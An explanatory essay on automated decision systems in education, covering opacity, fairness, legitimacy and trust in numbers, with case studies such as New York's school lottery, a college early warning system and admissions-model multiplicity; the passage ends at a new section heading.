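# Opacity and the appearance of statistical objectivity in automated education decisions

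## What are automated decision systems in education, and what makes a decision legitimate?

An automated decision system is a formula, statistical model or AI model whose output makes or shapes a decision about a student or teacher. The category includes both a one-line rule that sorts applicants by grade average and a chatbot that marks essays. Private companies build many of these systems. Wang (2024), in *Algorithmic decisions in education governance*, argues that the systems' outputs amount to policy decisions in practice, because they have large public consequences and face little oversight.

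### The main uses

Admissions scoring gives each application a number, often a prediction of the grades the applicant would earn. Admissions officers make the decision, but *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) describes an option in which a college has them read only the applications above a cutoff. Applicants see an offer or a rejection, but usually not their score. School assignment starts with families' ranked choices. The district sets priorities, such as distance or a sibling already at the school, and software uses the choices and priorities to match children to seats. Families see the name of a school and perhaps a place on a waiting list.

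Grade standardisation adjusts marks or teachers' estimates so that a grade means roughly the same thing across schools and years. An exam authority makes the adjustment, and the student sees the final grade. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate, which runs an international school-leaving diploma, cancelled its spring exams and graded 170,000 students from nearly 150 countries with an algorithm that drew on historical and current data. Wang recounts that it did not disclose exactly how the algorithm worked. England also graded students by formula that summer.

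Early warning systems predict which students are likely to fail or drop out, so that staff can offer help. Many now forecast absence as well. Harvard CEPR's *Do Early Warning Systems Work?* explains that the alerts go to teachers, social workers and other staff. Those staff choose what to do, and the student may see none of this.

Automated marking gives an essay or short answer a mark, comments or both. A teacher can overrule the software in a classroom, while the testing body decides in a large testing programme. The student sees a mark, sometimes without learning that software produced it. Cheating detection covers programs that estimate whether AI wrote a piece of work and programs that watch students through a webcam during remote exams. An instructor or conduct panel decides whether to accuse the student, who sees the accusation but sometimes not the evidence behind it.

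Similar methods have been used to rate teachers. Houston's school district used EVAAS, proprietary software that compared students' test scores with predictions based on their past performance. Teachers saw their ratings but not how they were calculated, and said the software had led to unfair evaluations and even dismissals.

### How widely schools and colleges use them

It is easier to survey which tools teachers use than which decisions are made with them. In *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed American teachers about the 2024–25 school year for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Forty-five percent reported using AI grading tools, and roughly four in ten regularly used software to detect AI-written work. Twenty-four percent said AI had been added automatically to a tool they already used, so some of this adoption was not the teacher's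 choice.

The same survey found that 85 percent of teachers used AI overall. Gallup's *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 59 percent of school educators over the past year. The gap probably reflects how the surveys asked about use more than any fall in use. Laird and colleagues counted anyone who picked at least one item from a list of uses, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that use held steady over the past year. Neither figure distinguishes teachers who tried a grading tool once from those who let it decide every mark.

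Early warning systems are older and probably more common. Education Week (2024) reported that a large majority of American school districts had adopted them, and K-12 Dive called them the districts' most common measure against absence in 2023–24. Organizations are still releasing new ones. In July 2026, Education Week (2026) covered the Absence Forecast, a free tool from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

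There is plenty of evidence that AI is spreading through colleges, but less that shows what share of them use it. *Student Protections Haven’t Kept Up With Higher Ed’s Adoption of AI* (Sanchez, 2026) describes AI in almost every part of college operations, including admissions. EdTrust's *Higher Education Policymakers Are Focused on Preparing Students for AI* cites Georgia State University's expanded use of predictive analytics in enrolment and advising. Ellucian, which sells software to colleges and so has an interest in the result, found that executives ranked identifying at-risk students as the third most valuable use of AI.

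### Written rules, fitted models and language models

People tend to call all of these "the algorithm", which hides differences that matter to anyone trying to challenge one.

With a fixed rule, people write the criteria and a computer applies them. The attraction is consistency, since the same facts always get the same result. But *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) points out that programmers can mistranslate a policy into code, or fill its gaps with policy of their own. A fixed rule also can't take account of a fact that nobody anticipated. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a form used to decide who qualified for a state-funded carer. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that an amputee had none.

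To fit a model, analysts choose an outcome to reproduce or predict, gather past cases, and run a procedure that weights the inputs to match the past outcomes as closely as possible, so nobody sets the weights by hand. The outcome is sometimes a human judgment, such as a teacher's mark on an essay. A model fitted to teachers' past marks will reproduce their habits, including bad ones, but it may base its scores on different features of the essay. It might reward sophisticated vocabulary, which tends to accompany good writing but cannot show that an argument is coherent.

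Other fitted models predict an outcome, such as an applicant's future grade average. People can debate which criteria a written rule should include and how much each should count. A predictive model's weights are set by the fitting procedure, so the debate is largely about whether the college is really looking for a high grade average.

Designers have been moving away from written rules. In *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education*, McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh (2023) examined 62 papers proposing algorithms for higher education and found a shift towards neural networks and language processing, whose results are harder to explain. Almost half of the papers used at least one legally protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age, as an input. These were published proposals, so they are better evidence of where research was heading than of what colleges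 had installed.

A language model is also a fitted model, but its developers fitted it to a very large body of general text rather than to one school's records. When a teacher supplies an essay and a marking guide, the model generates a mark and a paragraph of reasons. The paragraph reads like an examiner's report, but it is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the mark. Submitting the same essay again can produce a different mark.

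Real systems mix the types. An early warning dashboard may get its probabilities from a fitted model and its colours from a fixed rule, such as "red above 60 percent", with a threshold that somebody chose.

### One student on a dashboard

Ruth, a hypothetical sixteen-year-old student, missed nine days of school in September after an operation and has recovered. In October her adviser's dashboard shows a red marker beside her name and a 71 percent risk of chronic absence, which in the United States usually means missing at least a tenth of school days.

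Ruth does not know about the marker, and her adviser does not know what produced it. This is opacity, which means that the people affected by a decision, or answerable for it, cannot find out how it was reached. Opacity depends on who is looking, since the company that built the model may understand it well. Transparency means disclosing information to a particular audience, so if the district gives the model's code to an auditor, it has been transparent to the auditor but not to Ruth. Contestability is her practical ability to challenge the decision and have it changed. Disclosure alone would not give her that ability, but she would have it if she could tell someone about the operation and that person could remove the marker.

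If a colleague had told the adviser, "I have a bad feeling about Ruth," the adviser would probably have asked why. But "71 percent" looks like a measurement, so he books a meeting instead. The number has statistical objectivity, meaning the appearance of neutrality that a decision gains when it comes from data and calculation rather than a person.

The model uses proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for something else. It uses days missed as a proxy for losing touch with school, and in Ruth's case the proxy is a poor one. A proxy can also stand in for a characteristic that the school is not allowed to use, as a home address can for race or income.

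Ruth is a false alarm, a student flagged as at risk or as cheating who is not. The opposite error is a missed student, who needs help but is not flagged. The number of each error a model makes depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome. In *Chronic Absenteeism Still a Struggle in 2024–2025*, Diliberti, Chu and colleagues (2025) estimated from a survey of school districts that about 22 percent of American students were chronically absent that year. The share varied widely among districts. It was 30 percent or more in 44 percent of urban districts, while 7 percent of all districts reported 5 percent or less.

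Suppose two schools with 1,000 students each run the same model. In both, it correctly flags 80 percent of the students who will be chronically absent and wrongly flags about 7 percent of those who will not.

| | School with a 22% base rate | School with a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students who will be chronically absent | 220 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 176 | 40 |
| Missed students | 44 | 10 |
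| False alarms | 56 | 68 |
| Predictions that prove right | 90% | 92% |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 24% | 63% |

The model looks slightly more accurate in the second school, even though nearly two in three of its flags there are wrong. A model that flagged nobody in that school would be right 95 percent of the time. The Absence Forecast was correct in 88 to 92 percent of cases in tests, but that headline result is therefore hard to interpret alone. A school would also want to know the base rate and the error profile, meaning the pattern of mistakes by type and by group of people.

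Ruth might also have escaped the red marker under a different model that was just as accurate overall. Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

### Accuracy, fairness and legitimacy

Even if the dashboard were right nine times in ten, that would not settle whether the school should use it. Accuracy is only how closely an output matches what it is meant to predict or measure. A model can predict college grades well and still be unfair. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of Advanced Placement courses, college-level classes that many schools in poor districts do not offer. A model that gives credit for these courses penalises students whose schools did not offer them.

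Fairness has two parts. The first, procedural fairness, concerns how someone makes a decision. It depends on whether they apply the same rules to everyone, rely on relevant information, give reasons and listen to objections. Consistency alone is not enough. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The method is consistent but arbitrary, because shoe colour has nothing to do with winning races.

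Distributive fairness concerns who gets what. When the adviser spends an hour with Ruth, a missed student does not get that hour. People disagree about the right standard. Kizilcec and Lee distinguish equality, where every group gains the same amount, from equity, where the group that starts behind gains more. Error rates alone do not show which a school has achieved. Narayanan (2025) argues more broadly in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. That seems right for dashboards, where a flag might lead to tutoring in one school and a disciplinary letter in another.

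One part can be present without the other. A college that admitted students by random number generator would not discriminate against any group, and its selections would predict nothing. Kizilcec and Lee still call that process unfair because it is arbitrary and unaccountable, though defenders of lotteries would disagree.

Legitimacy can be perceived or normative. A decision has perceived legitimacy if people accept it, and the body that made it, as rightful. It has normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance, whether or not people give it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) criticize writers on automated systems for repeatedly shifting from the normative sense to the perceived one.

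A decision can have perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy. Over some twenty years, for example, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on evidence from faulty software. A decision can also have normative legitimacy without being perceived as legitimate. An elected school board might hold hearings, publish a reasonable rule for assigning places and hear appeals, and most parents might still hate the rule. Legitimacy doesn't require accuracy either. A teacher who misjudges an essay gives it the wrong mark, but she still had the authority to mark it. Roger Taylor, who chaired England's exam regulator in 2020, has argued that one can rationally prefer a legitimate system to a more accurate but illegitimate one. *Legitimacy and Ofqual* (Kernohan, 2021) discusses this view.

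Writers disagree about what would make an automated decision deserve acceptance. For Stone and Mittelstadt, legitimacy concerns why anyone may hold this power at all, a question that comes before whether they use it fairly or accurately. They think consent will often fail to justify that power, because these systems are opaque and people rarely choose to be subject to them. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also put legitimacy before fairness between groups, but they give much more weight to good reasons and the chance to correct mistakes. Stone and Mittelstadt list them among the writers they think confuse legitimacy with other virtues. The practical difference between the two views may be small for a student with a wrong grade, but it is larger when a company sets the cutoffs without democratic authorisation.

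### The central claim

Critics of automated decisions in education often claim that opacity and the look of objectivity together let biased outcomes pass unchallenged. Stone and Mittelstadt write that automated systems convey an "illusion of objectivity", which implies that their use is morally permissible. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest that a "veneer of objective assessment" may make people less inclined to investigate. Both describe a plausible mechanism, but neither measures how strong it is.

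The claim holds only if the outcomes are biased and people accept them more readily than they would the same outcomes from a person. The comparison matters because human judgment is also opaque and biased, and defenders of automation argue that models are often demonstrably less biased. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that this compares models with the wrong alternative. Institutions seldom leave admissions to one person's private judgment. Because people are unreliable, institutions add procedures for giving reasons and correcting errors, and software can remove those procedures.

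Two of the best-known cases did not go unchallenged, despite the appearance of statistical objectivity. International Baccalaureate students protested around the world within days of seeing their grades, and Houston's teachers sued and reached a settlement in which the district agreed to stop using EVAAS. Opacity did hamper both groups, though. Wang notes that students could not effectively contest their grades without details of the algorithm. The students had at least seen a grade they could object to, whereas Ruth has never seen her marker.

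## Why are these systems hard to inspect?

Ruth's adviser could not explain her red marker, and any of the three kinds of opacity that Burrell (2016) describes in *How the machine thinks* could be the reason. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or the state, and the vendor might keep its model secret. The second is technical illiteracy, since the vendor might publish the model in a form that the adviser has no training to read. The third is the complexity of learned models working at scale, which might combine so many inputs that even their builders cannot say in plain terms why Ruth was flagged. Burrell was writing about systems such as spam filters and credit scores, but her categories also apply to schools.

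The remedy depends on why a system is opaque. A court can order a company to hand over its code, but that won't help a parent who can't read it. Teaching the parent to code won't help much either if the model has hundreds of interacting inputs. Schools and colleges also add organisational problems. They buy software without seeing how it works, divide responsibility among so many offices that nobody can answer for the result, and often fail to tell people that a system is in use.

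### The case for secrecy

Institutions that deliberately keep a system secret usually say that disclosure would let people game it or would expose a trade secret.

The worry about gaming is sometimes reasonable. If a testing company revealed that its essay marker rewards long words, students could memorise long words and get higher marks without writing better essays. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming roughly as strategic behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. They argue that disclosure seriously raises the risk only if four conditions all hold. The proxy must be loose enough to manipulate, the disclosure must concern something people can change, changing it must be worth their while, and the change must improve the score without making the person more deserving.

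The long words meet all four conditions, but many disclosures don't. A student who learns that an engineering college gives weight to calculus, and takes it as a result, is better prepared for engineering. If Ruth learned that her marker came from her absences in September, she could tell someone about the operation, which would correct a mistake. Students can't manipulate the choice of training data or of the outcome to predict, so fear of gaming is no reason to hide those choices. A college that still worries about applicants gaming the system can show the sensitive details to an auditor instead.

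The argument for trade secrecy is that fewer companies would spend years developing a scoring system if rivals could easily copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept this in principle but think it covers fewer cases than vendors suggest. The public has already paid for a system that a public body builds itself, and a developer commissioned to build a custom system can include the development cost in the price. The argument still applies to products sold off the shelf. Much school software is probably sold this way, so the argument may be stronger in education than in government generally.

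Cofone and Strandburg doubt that secrecy should be unlimited. The law normally allows competitors to take a product apart or invent the same thing independently, which limits how long a secret lasts. A competitor can't easily take apart a dropout model, because its results are scattered among thousands of students and the college holds the data. Buyers also struggle to judge how good such a model is, even after using it, so the profits that secrecy protects may not go to the best product.

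Their main objection, though, is to letting the people who run a system decide what to disclose about it. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party acts for another who can't easily check the work. Here the public is the principal, and the college and its vendor are the agents. The agents may choose a cheap or convenient proxy because students bear the consequences of its errors. They may also work hardest on the errors that people will notice. For instance, a college learns when a student it admitted fails, but seldom learns that one it rejected would have done well.

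Disclosing how a system works exposes the college and the vendor to lawsuits and embarrassment, while most of the benefits go to other people. They therefore have reason to exaggerate both the risk that people will game the system and the value of their trade secrets. They might even prefer an inscrutable model because it shields them from scrutiny.

This argument is based on incentives and doesn't show how often anyone acts on them. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that warnings about disclosure may be sincere and are sometimes right. But they make a good case for letting someone else make the final decision about disclosure, and they propose using error profiles to decide when a body must disclose more, in stages.

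### New York's school lottery

New York City's admissions lottery is Cofone and Strandburg's opening example of opacity. The example is useful partly because the facts are more complicated than their account.

The matching software considers each student for their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its number of seats. Rejected students move to their next choice, where they may displace someone with lower priority. This continues until every student has a seat or has run out of choices. Schools set priority groups, such as residents of the borough, and a random number determines each student's order within a group. Each student has the same number at every school.

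In 2021 that number became much more important. The pandemic had disrupted tests and grades, so the city replaced academic screening with lotteries at all middle schools and some selective high schools. About 7 percent of high school applicants, close to 5,000 students, got none of their choices that year. Parents wanted to see the numbers, but the education department refused. Marian (2023), a computer scientist who worked with the parents, recounts what happened next in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing*.

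The department first told parents that the numbers were "truly random" but were long strings of characters that families would not understand. It also said that a number would not reveal a child's chances, because those depended on who else applied. Parents then filed requests under the state's freedom of information law, and the department began to release numbers by email after the 2021 match. In 2022 it put them on the admissions website a week before applications were due, and by the 2023 season applicants could see them from the start.

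Parents received a string of 32 characters with no explanation. This is a clear case of what Burrell calls technical illiteracy, because the information had been disclosed and most people still couldn't use it. Marian recognised the string as a standard random identifier written in base 16, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and then a to f. The department would not say how it sorted the strings, but she worked out from results that families sent her that lower strings came first. A string starting with 0 was therefore in the best sixteenth, and the first two characters were enough to place a student to within about 0.4 percentage points.

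The department also declined to give percentiles, saying it could not calculate a student's relative rank until applications closed. Marian calls this technically correct but shows by simulation that it hardly matters. At a school with 600 applicants, she expects a number beginning "3a" to fall at the 23rd percentile, and in 80 percent of her simulations it fell between the 21st and the 25th.

Families also asked for the cutoffs, meaning the worst lottery number that had got a student into each school. The department replied that it had not compiled them and that doing so would take extensive programming. So Marian surveyed parents and estimated the cutoffs herself. She found that applicants to Beacon High School, which is very popular, had needed both a perfect essay score and a lottery number beginning with 6 or lower. Another school had given every essay the maximum score, so admission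 depended on the lottery. Students with bad numbers had been writing essays for schools they could not get into, and teachers at Beacon had been grading those essays.

Opacity also hid the department's failure to follow its own rules. It had announced that students would get a new random number for each waiting list. Parents became suspicious after comparing waiting-list positions, and in July 2022 the department confirmed that it had not redrawn the numbers for some schools. Students who had been unlucky in the main round were unlucky again on those lists, and no one gave a reason.

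Cofone and Strandburg, citing Marian, write that officials justify keeping the process from families by appealing to trade secrecy and gaming. But the reasons Marian records are the ones above, about complexity, usefulness and programming effort. Gaming would have been a weak excuse, because families can't normally change a random number. The one exception came in 2022, when some parents found that cancelling and restarting an application produced a new number, so a family could have kept drawing until it got a good one. Families could have exploited this only because they could see their numbers, which is also how the parents discovered it.

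Their description of the process as undisclosed is also out of date. NYC Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* now explains the sort order and prints the code that generates the numbers. Chalkbeat's *NYC Education Department developing tool to help applicants gauge high school admissions* (2024) reported that the city was developing a tool to show applicants their chances, and NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer* describes the finished version. It rates an applicant's chance at most high school programs as low, medium or high, where "high" means about 99 percent and "low" about 1 percent. Economists calculated the chances by rerunning the previous year's match 1,000 times with small variations.

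Outside researchers still have much less data to work with. Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026), in *Rules, Choice, and Chance*, note that only aggregate data on New York's match are public, because individual families' rankings are sensitive. They use an example of four students to show why that is a problem. Requiring each student to list at least three schools reduces the share without a place from 25 percent to zero, but it also reduces the share who get their first choice from 75 percent to 50 percent. If a city published only the first figure, the change would look like a pure improvement. To study the real system, the researchers had to generate artificial rankings that reproduced the published totals.

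Disclosure can also do harm that neither of the usual defences covers. Naghizadeh and Wang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, model what students do when they learn their numbers before applying. Some students with good numbers who only mildly prefer a popular school will then apply there, gaining a little but crowding out students who wanted it much more. This isn't gaming, because nobody has pretended to be more eligible than they are. The overall result can be worse or better than if the city had kept the numbers hidden, depending on how much students' preferences differ. Naghizadeh and Wang prove their results only for students who list a single school and use simulations for longer lists, so it is hard to say whether disclosure helped or hurt students overall in New York. Their argument concerns only when to release the numbers, so it gives no reason to hide the code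 or to withhold the numbers after the match.

Disclosure also does not reach everyone equally. Only 9 percent of the families who answered Marian's 2023 survey had low incomes, compared with about 72 percent of applicants. She expected her findings to help the most privileged families most. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues make the same point about the first release of the numbers.

### A college that could not see into its own model

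A private vendor runs New York's match. Marian reports that errors in earlier matches coincided with a change of vendor, and that the department declined to explain what checks it had imposed on the new one. Cofone and Strandburg note that vendors' contracts with public agencies contain confidentiality terms, but they also quote the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who argues that governments can use those contracts to require disclosure instead.

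Sometimes the institution using a system knows little more about it than the public does. In *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) studied Centennial College, a public college in Ontario where McConvey works. They interviewed 33 people, from students to vice presidents, over four months in 2023. The college had two sets of models for forecasting enrolment and an early warning system that predicted whether each student would graduate.

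A single data scientist built all of them, using a commercial product called DataRobot. He loaded the student records and chose what to predict. DataRobot then cleaned the data, filled in missing values, trained several kinds of model and recommended one. He thought the recommended model was some group of decision trees, but said it was "not directly visible to us". He didn't know why the college had chosen DataRobot, because an earlier team had bought it.

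The vendor is only partly to blame. The data scientist also said that his team did not look at the details of the algorithms, which suggests some lack of curiosity as well as lack of access. He also refused to tell the researchers how accurate the early warning system was, saying only that it was "more than half" and that he would not use a model that was right less than 60 percent of the time. That is a low standard, since a model that flagged nobody would meet it at any college where at least 60 percent of students graduate.

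The college's advisers knew even less. Staff sorted the predicted probabilities into red, yellow and green, and the advisers' software displayed only the colour. McConvey and Guha give no reason for withholding the probability. As a result, an adviser couldn't distinguish a student who was barely red from one who was almost certain to drop out, or tell whether a student's grades were falling or she had merely started in the winter. For students who had not yet arrived, the most informative combination was application season, age and program. This surprised the advising team, who had their own rules of thumb and couldn't work out why the combination mattered or what to do about it. But a director on the team concluded that the result was "hard to argue with" because it was based on ten years of data.

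Nobody was clearly responsible for the system. The same director thought her side was responsible for the project and the data team for the mathematics. When McConvey and Guha asked how the college checked for bias, she said she trusted the data team to do it. The data scientist relied on DataRobot's automatic check and said he could do little to change the result except choose different inputs. No person at the college was examining the model for bias, though both answers sounded reasonable.

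Many of the people affected did not know these systems were in use. A professor who had taught at Centennial since 2014 could only guess which data-driven systems it used, although one of them predicted how students would do in courses like the professor's own. Lack of notice may be the most effective source of opacity, even though it is the least interesting technically. Parents in New York could at least campaign for their children's numbers, because they knew the numbers existed.

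Centennial is one college, and others may buy these systems more carefully. But most of what went wrong there would be easy to fix. The college could have published the accuracy figure, made someone responsible for the system and told the faculty about it without knowing anything more about the algorithm.

### When equally good models disagree

Even if a college did all of that and published its model, some applicants would still not get a good reason for their results, because equally accurate models can give the same applicant different outcomes (predictive multiplicity).

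In *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) measured this using nearly 60,000 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. The university had used test scores to decide which applications to read first, but after making tests optional, it explored using a model instead. Lee and colleagues trained such a model on three years of applications to predict whether the university would admit each applicant. They then used it to rank the following year's 15,540 applicants and treated the top fifth as the group staff would read first.

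Next, they repeated the exercise 1,000 times, each time drawing a new training set at random from the same past applications, so that some applications appeared more than once and others were left out. The method and the applicants to be ranked stayed the same. No admissions officer would regard the differences between the training sets as meaningful.

To measure the effect on one applicant, Lee and colleagues calculated the probability that two of the 1,000 models, picked at random, would agree on whether that person belonged in the top fifth. If M₁ of the M models put the applicant in the top fifth and M₀ do not, this probability is 1 − 2M₁M₀ / (M(M − 1)). If the models split 500 to 500, the applicant scores about 0.5, which is as arbitrary as a coin toss. The researchers counted a result as consistent if it scored at least 0.95, which requires about 975 of the 1,000 models to agree. They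 ran the test with and without data on race because the US Supreme Court had banned race-conscious admissions in 2023.

| Share of all applicants | Model using race data | Model without race data |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top fifth | 9% | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Result depends on the sample | 31% | 42% |

Only 9 percent of applicants were reliably in the top 20 percent. So in any one version of the model, more than half of the top places went to applicants whom other versions might have left out. Without race data, that share rose to three-quarters. The versions were more consistent about who did not belong near the top, as one would expect when a university has many more strong applicants than places.

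These were simulations, and ranking in the top fifth means that an application would be read early, not that the applicant would get an offer. Lee and colleagues assume that the order matters because the class may fill up before staff reach the later applications. That seems plausible and matches what the admissions office told them, but they couldn't measure the effect. A strict threshold of 0.95 also makes the arbitrary group look larger than a looser one would, although the same pattern held at other thresholds.

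Suppose 400 of the 1,000 models would put an applicant named Daniel in the top fifth, but the college happens to use one of the other 600. The college publishes everything, so Daniel can follow each step of the calculation and confirm that the computer made no mistake. He missed the top fifth partly because the training data happened to contain some past applicants more than once and others not at all. That explains his rank but doesn't justify it, because it has nothing to do with him.

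Complexity makes inspection harder. Lee and colleagues' model started from 302 pieces of information about an applicant, and the effect of each piece can depend on many others. At Centennial, the season of application meant little until the model combined it with age and program. Even with a complete account of such a model, Daniel may learn which combination lowered his score but not why it should count against anyone.

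Cofone and Strandburg think people exaggerate the problem of technical opacity. They argue that institutions choose how complicated their models are, and that simpler ones often perform nearly as well. Even when a model is inscrutable, an institution can disclose the model's goal, training data and error rates. They are right that this would let the public judge the system as a whole. People could see, for example, that the university's model learned from past admissions decisions and might repeat their flaws. But Daniel wants to know about his own application, and he would learn little about it from those disclosures.

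### Are human decisions any easier to inspect?

Daniel might have done no better with human readers. An admissions officer who reads his file after lunch may like it less than she would have in the morning, and neither of them would know. Lee and colleagues did not compare their models with human readers, so their study can't show that the models were more arbitrary. They cite research at Oxford by Zimdars, who found in 2010 that reviewers' unconscious bias favoured applicants who were white, male and from professional families.

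One fair objection is that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, discussed below, credits this objection to Zerilli and colleagues. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes a similar point about courts, arguing that judges are the real black boxes. An algorithm is more consistent than a judge, and if it is simple and public, anyone can check it for bias and fix it. A model like Centennial's is not simple enough to be checked this way.

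New York offers some support for the objection that human judgment can be harder to inspect than code. The lottery was a short piece of code that the city could publish on a web page. People scored the essays, and it took a parents' survey to discover that one school had given everyone full marks. The city's new tool still does not show applicants' chances of admission to programs that select by audition or assessment, where human judgment often matters most.

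One response is to hold human and automated decisions to the same standard. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque decision can threaten the autonomy of the people it affects even when the decision is good, whether a person or a machine makes it. For example, an applicant who doesn't know why a college turned her down has to guess whether to retake a course or apply somewhere else. This response removes the double standard, but a consistent critic would then also have to object to selective colleges rejecting thousands of people every year without telling them why.

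*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) concedes that human decisions are opaque too, but points out that institutions have spent a long time learning to manage the problem by writing down criteria, training staff to recognise bias and giving important decisions to panels. Nobody can look inside an examiner's head, but a student can ask her to justify a mark and a second examiner can read the same essay. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that software can remove such procedures. At Centennial, an adviser who wanted to question a red marker had nobody who could explain it.

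This is the strongest answer to the charge of a double standard, but it falls short. The existence of panels and bias training doesn't show that they work. An examiner may think of her reasons after she has made the decision. A college could also build similar safeguards around a model. In some respects that should be easier, because a college can run a model on the same application 1,000 times with one detail changed, which isn't practical with an admissions officer.

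The reply is therefore a stronger objection to how institutions often use these systems than to the systems themselves. It's unreasonable to expect a college to explain every branch of a decision tree when it can't explain its own interviewers' decisions. But that doesn't justify Centennial keeping its model's accuracy figure secret. Its data scientist already had that figure, whereas finding out how often its advisers' hunches were right would have taken a research project.

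## Why do numbers look more neutral than personal judgment?

Ruth's adviser would have questioned a colleague's bad feeling about her, but he accepted "71 percent". Sociologists and historians have tried to explain this kind of deference to numbers for about a century. Many of their explanations start with favouritism, because people who fear an official will help his friends have good reason to want a rule.

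### Rules "without regard for persons"

In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1921) wrote that for most of history, rulers relied on courtiers and servants with undefined powers and handed out privileges one person at a time. A modern office instead hires people who meet general requirements, decides cases under general rules and keeps written files. Anyone who dislikes a decision can appeal to a higher office.

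Weber wrote that officials apply "calculable rules" and do so "without regard for persons". Roughly, a rule is calculable if anyone who knows the rule and the facts can work out the result in advance. An official who disregards persons ignores an applicant's family connections, but he also ignores her recent operation unless the rule mentions operations.

Weber's model of bureaucracy was an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model, and the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) criticizes later readers for treating it as a description of real offices. One corrupt office therefore wouldn't refute Weber. But his argument assumes that written rules restrain officials, and using it to explain why rules have authority also assumes that people value the restraint more than they mind the rigidity. This explanation would be weakened if offices with detailed rules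 had as much favouritism as offices without them, or if the public trusted them no more.

Examinations applied the same idea to candidates. In imperial China, clerks recopied examination papers so that the examiners couldn't recognise anyone's handwriting. British reformers in the 1850s wanted competitive examinations to replace patronage in the civil service. But an impartial examiner can still pass mostly rich candidates. In the translation that *The Anthropology of the State* reprints, Weber observes that officials may come mainly from privileged families because the required training costs so much.

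### Why distrusted officials turn to numbers

Weber's model doesn't explain why some professions tie themselves to formulas while others keep using their judgment. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) argues, as he did in his book *Trust in Numbers*, that the difference depends largely on trust. People whom the public trusts can defend a decision as their considered judgment, while those it distrusts need a procedure that seems to leave them no choice.

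Such a procedure is meant to achieve mechanical objectivity, which means following fixed rules so closely that the result doesn't depend on who applies them. This is different from accuracy, since two clerks can apply the same bad formula and get the same wrong answer. It is also different from looking neutral, since a decision can look neutral because it came from a calculation even if somebody bent the rules.

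Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and canals. From 1936, the law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. The members of Congress who reviewed the figures mostly wanted projects for their own districts, so they didn't examine them closely. But electricity companies and railways disliked the competition and sent people to the hearings to question how the Corps had calculated its figures. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, used its own method and reached a contradictory result about a dam on the Kings River in California, which the two agencies fought over for more than a decade. The government responded by pushing for uniform methods and bringing in economists to apply them.

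On this account, the Corps relied on calculation because it was vulnerable. Porter describes the influence of such experts as "power grounded in a presumption of impotence", meaning that others let them take part in important decisions on the understanding that they are only following the rules.

He tells a similar story about schools. In the early twentieth century, American school systems had to sort hundreds of thousands of pupils, and mental tests let administrators do this without relying on teachers. Teachers lost some influence over these decisions, even though they knew the children best. The tests also gave administrators an answer for suspicious parents who thought their child should move up faster or deserved a place at a selective university.

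Porter doesn't believe the rules remove judgment. He writes that accountants make many discreet judgments while appearing to do routine sums. Statisticians disagreed fiercely about the right methods, but textbooks for social scientists presented a single correct method.

If Porter is right, secure elites should calculate less than insecure ones, and a weak profession should suffer when it admits that its numbers involve judgment. The first prediction has some support from the French researcher Frédéric Le Play, who claimed in 1885 that a state with a hereditary aristocracy hardly needed statistics because the aristocrats had been raised to govern. The second prediction looks weaker. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, points to environmental risk assessment, where everyone knows that values and assumptions affect the figures and the field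 has become stronger by admitting it.

A college with 15,000 applications and a small staff might want a formula to save time, even if everybody trusted its judgment.

### How an honest examination can pass on privilege

The French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron argued in *Reproduction in Education, Society and Culture* (1970) that even an examination free of favouritism can turn inherited advantage into apparent merit.

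Some families give their children a way of speaking, familiarity with books and confidence about what teachers want. Bourdieu and Passeron call this cultural capital. Schools reward it without teaching it to everyone, and examinations then record it as ability. The certificates students receive for passing don't record this family advantage, and a student who fails may conclude that he wasn't clever enough and accept a result that his upbringing did much to produce.

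They also point out that an examination compares only the people who sit it. Many working-class children have already left school or chosen a less prestigious course by then, and blind marking does not help them. The public argues about who passed and failed, and pays much less attention to those who never entered.

The argument holds only if examinations reward some social polish as well as knowledge, schools fail to teach that polish, and people accept the results as deserved. Evidence that marks predict later performance equally well for rich and poor students would count against the first claim. It wouldn't show that richer students had earned their advantage, though, because a child can inherit the chance to acquire a real skill. Widespread anger among students who fail would count against the third claim. Defenders of the theory can explain away some awkward evidence too easily, for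 instance by treating every poor student who succeeds as an exception that makes the system look open.

### The modern claim about algorithms

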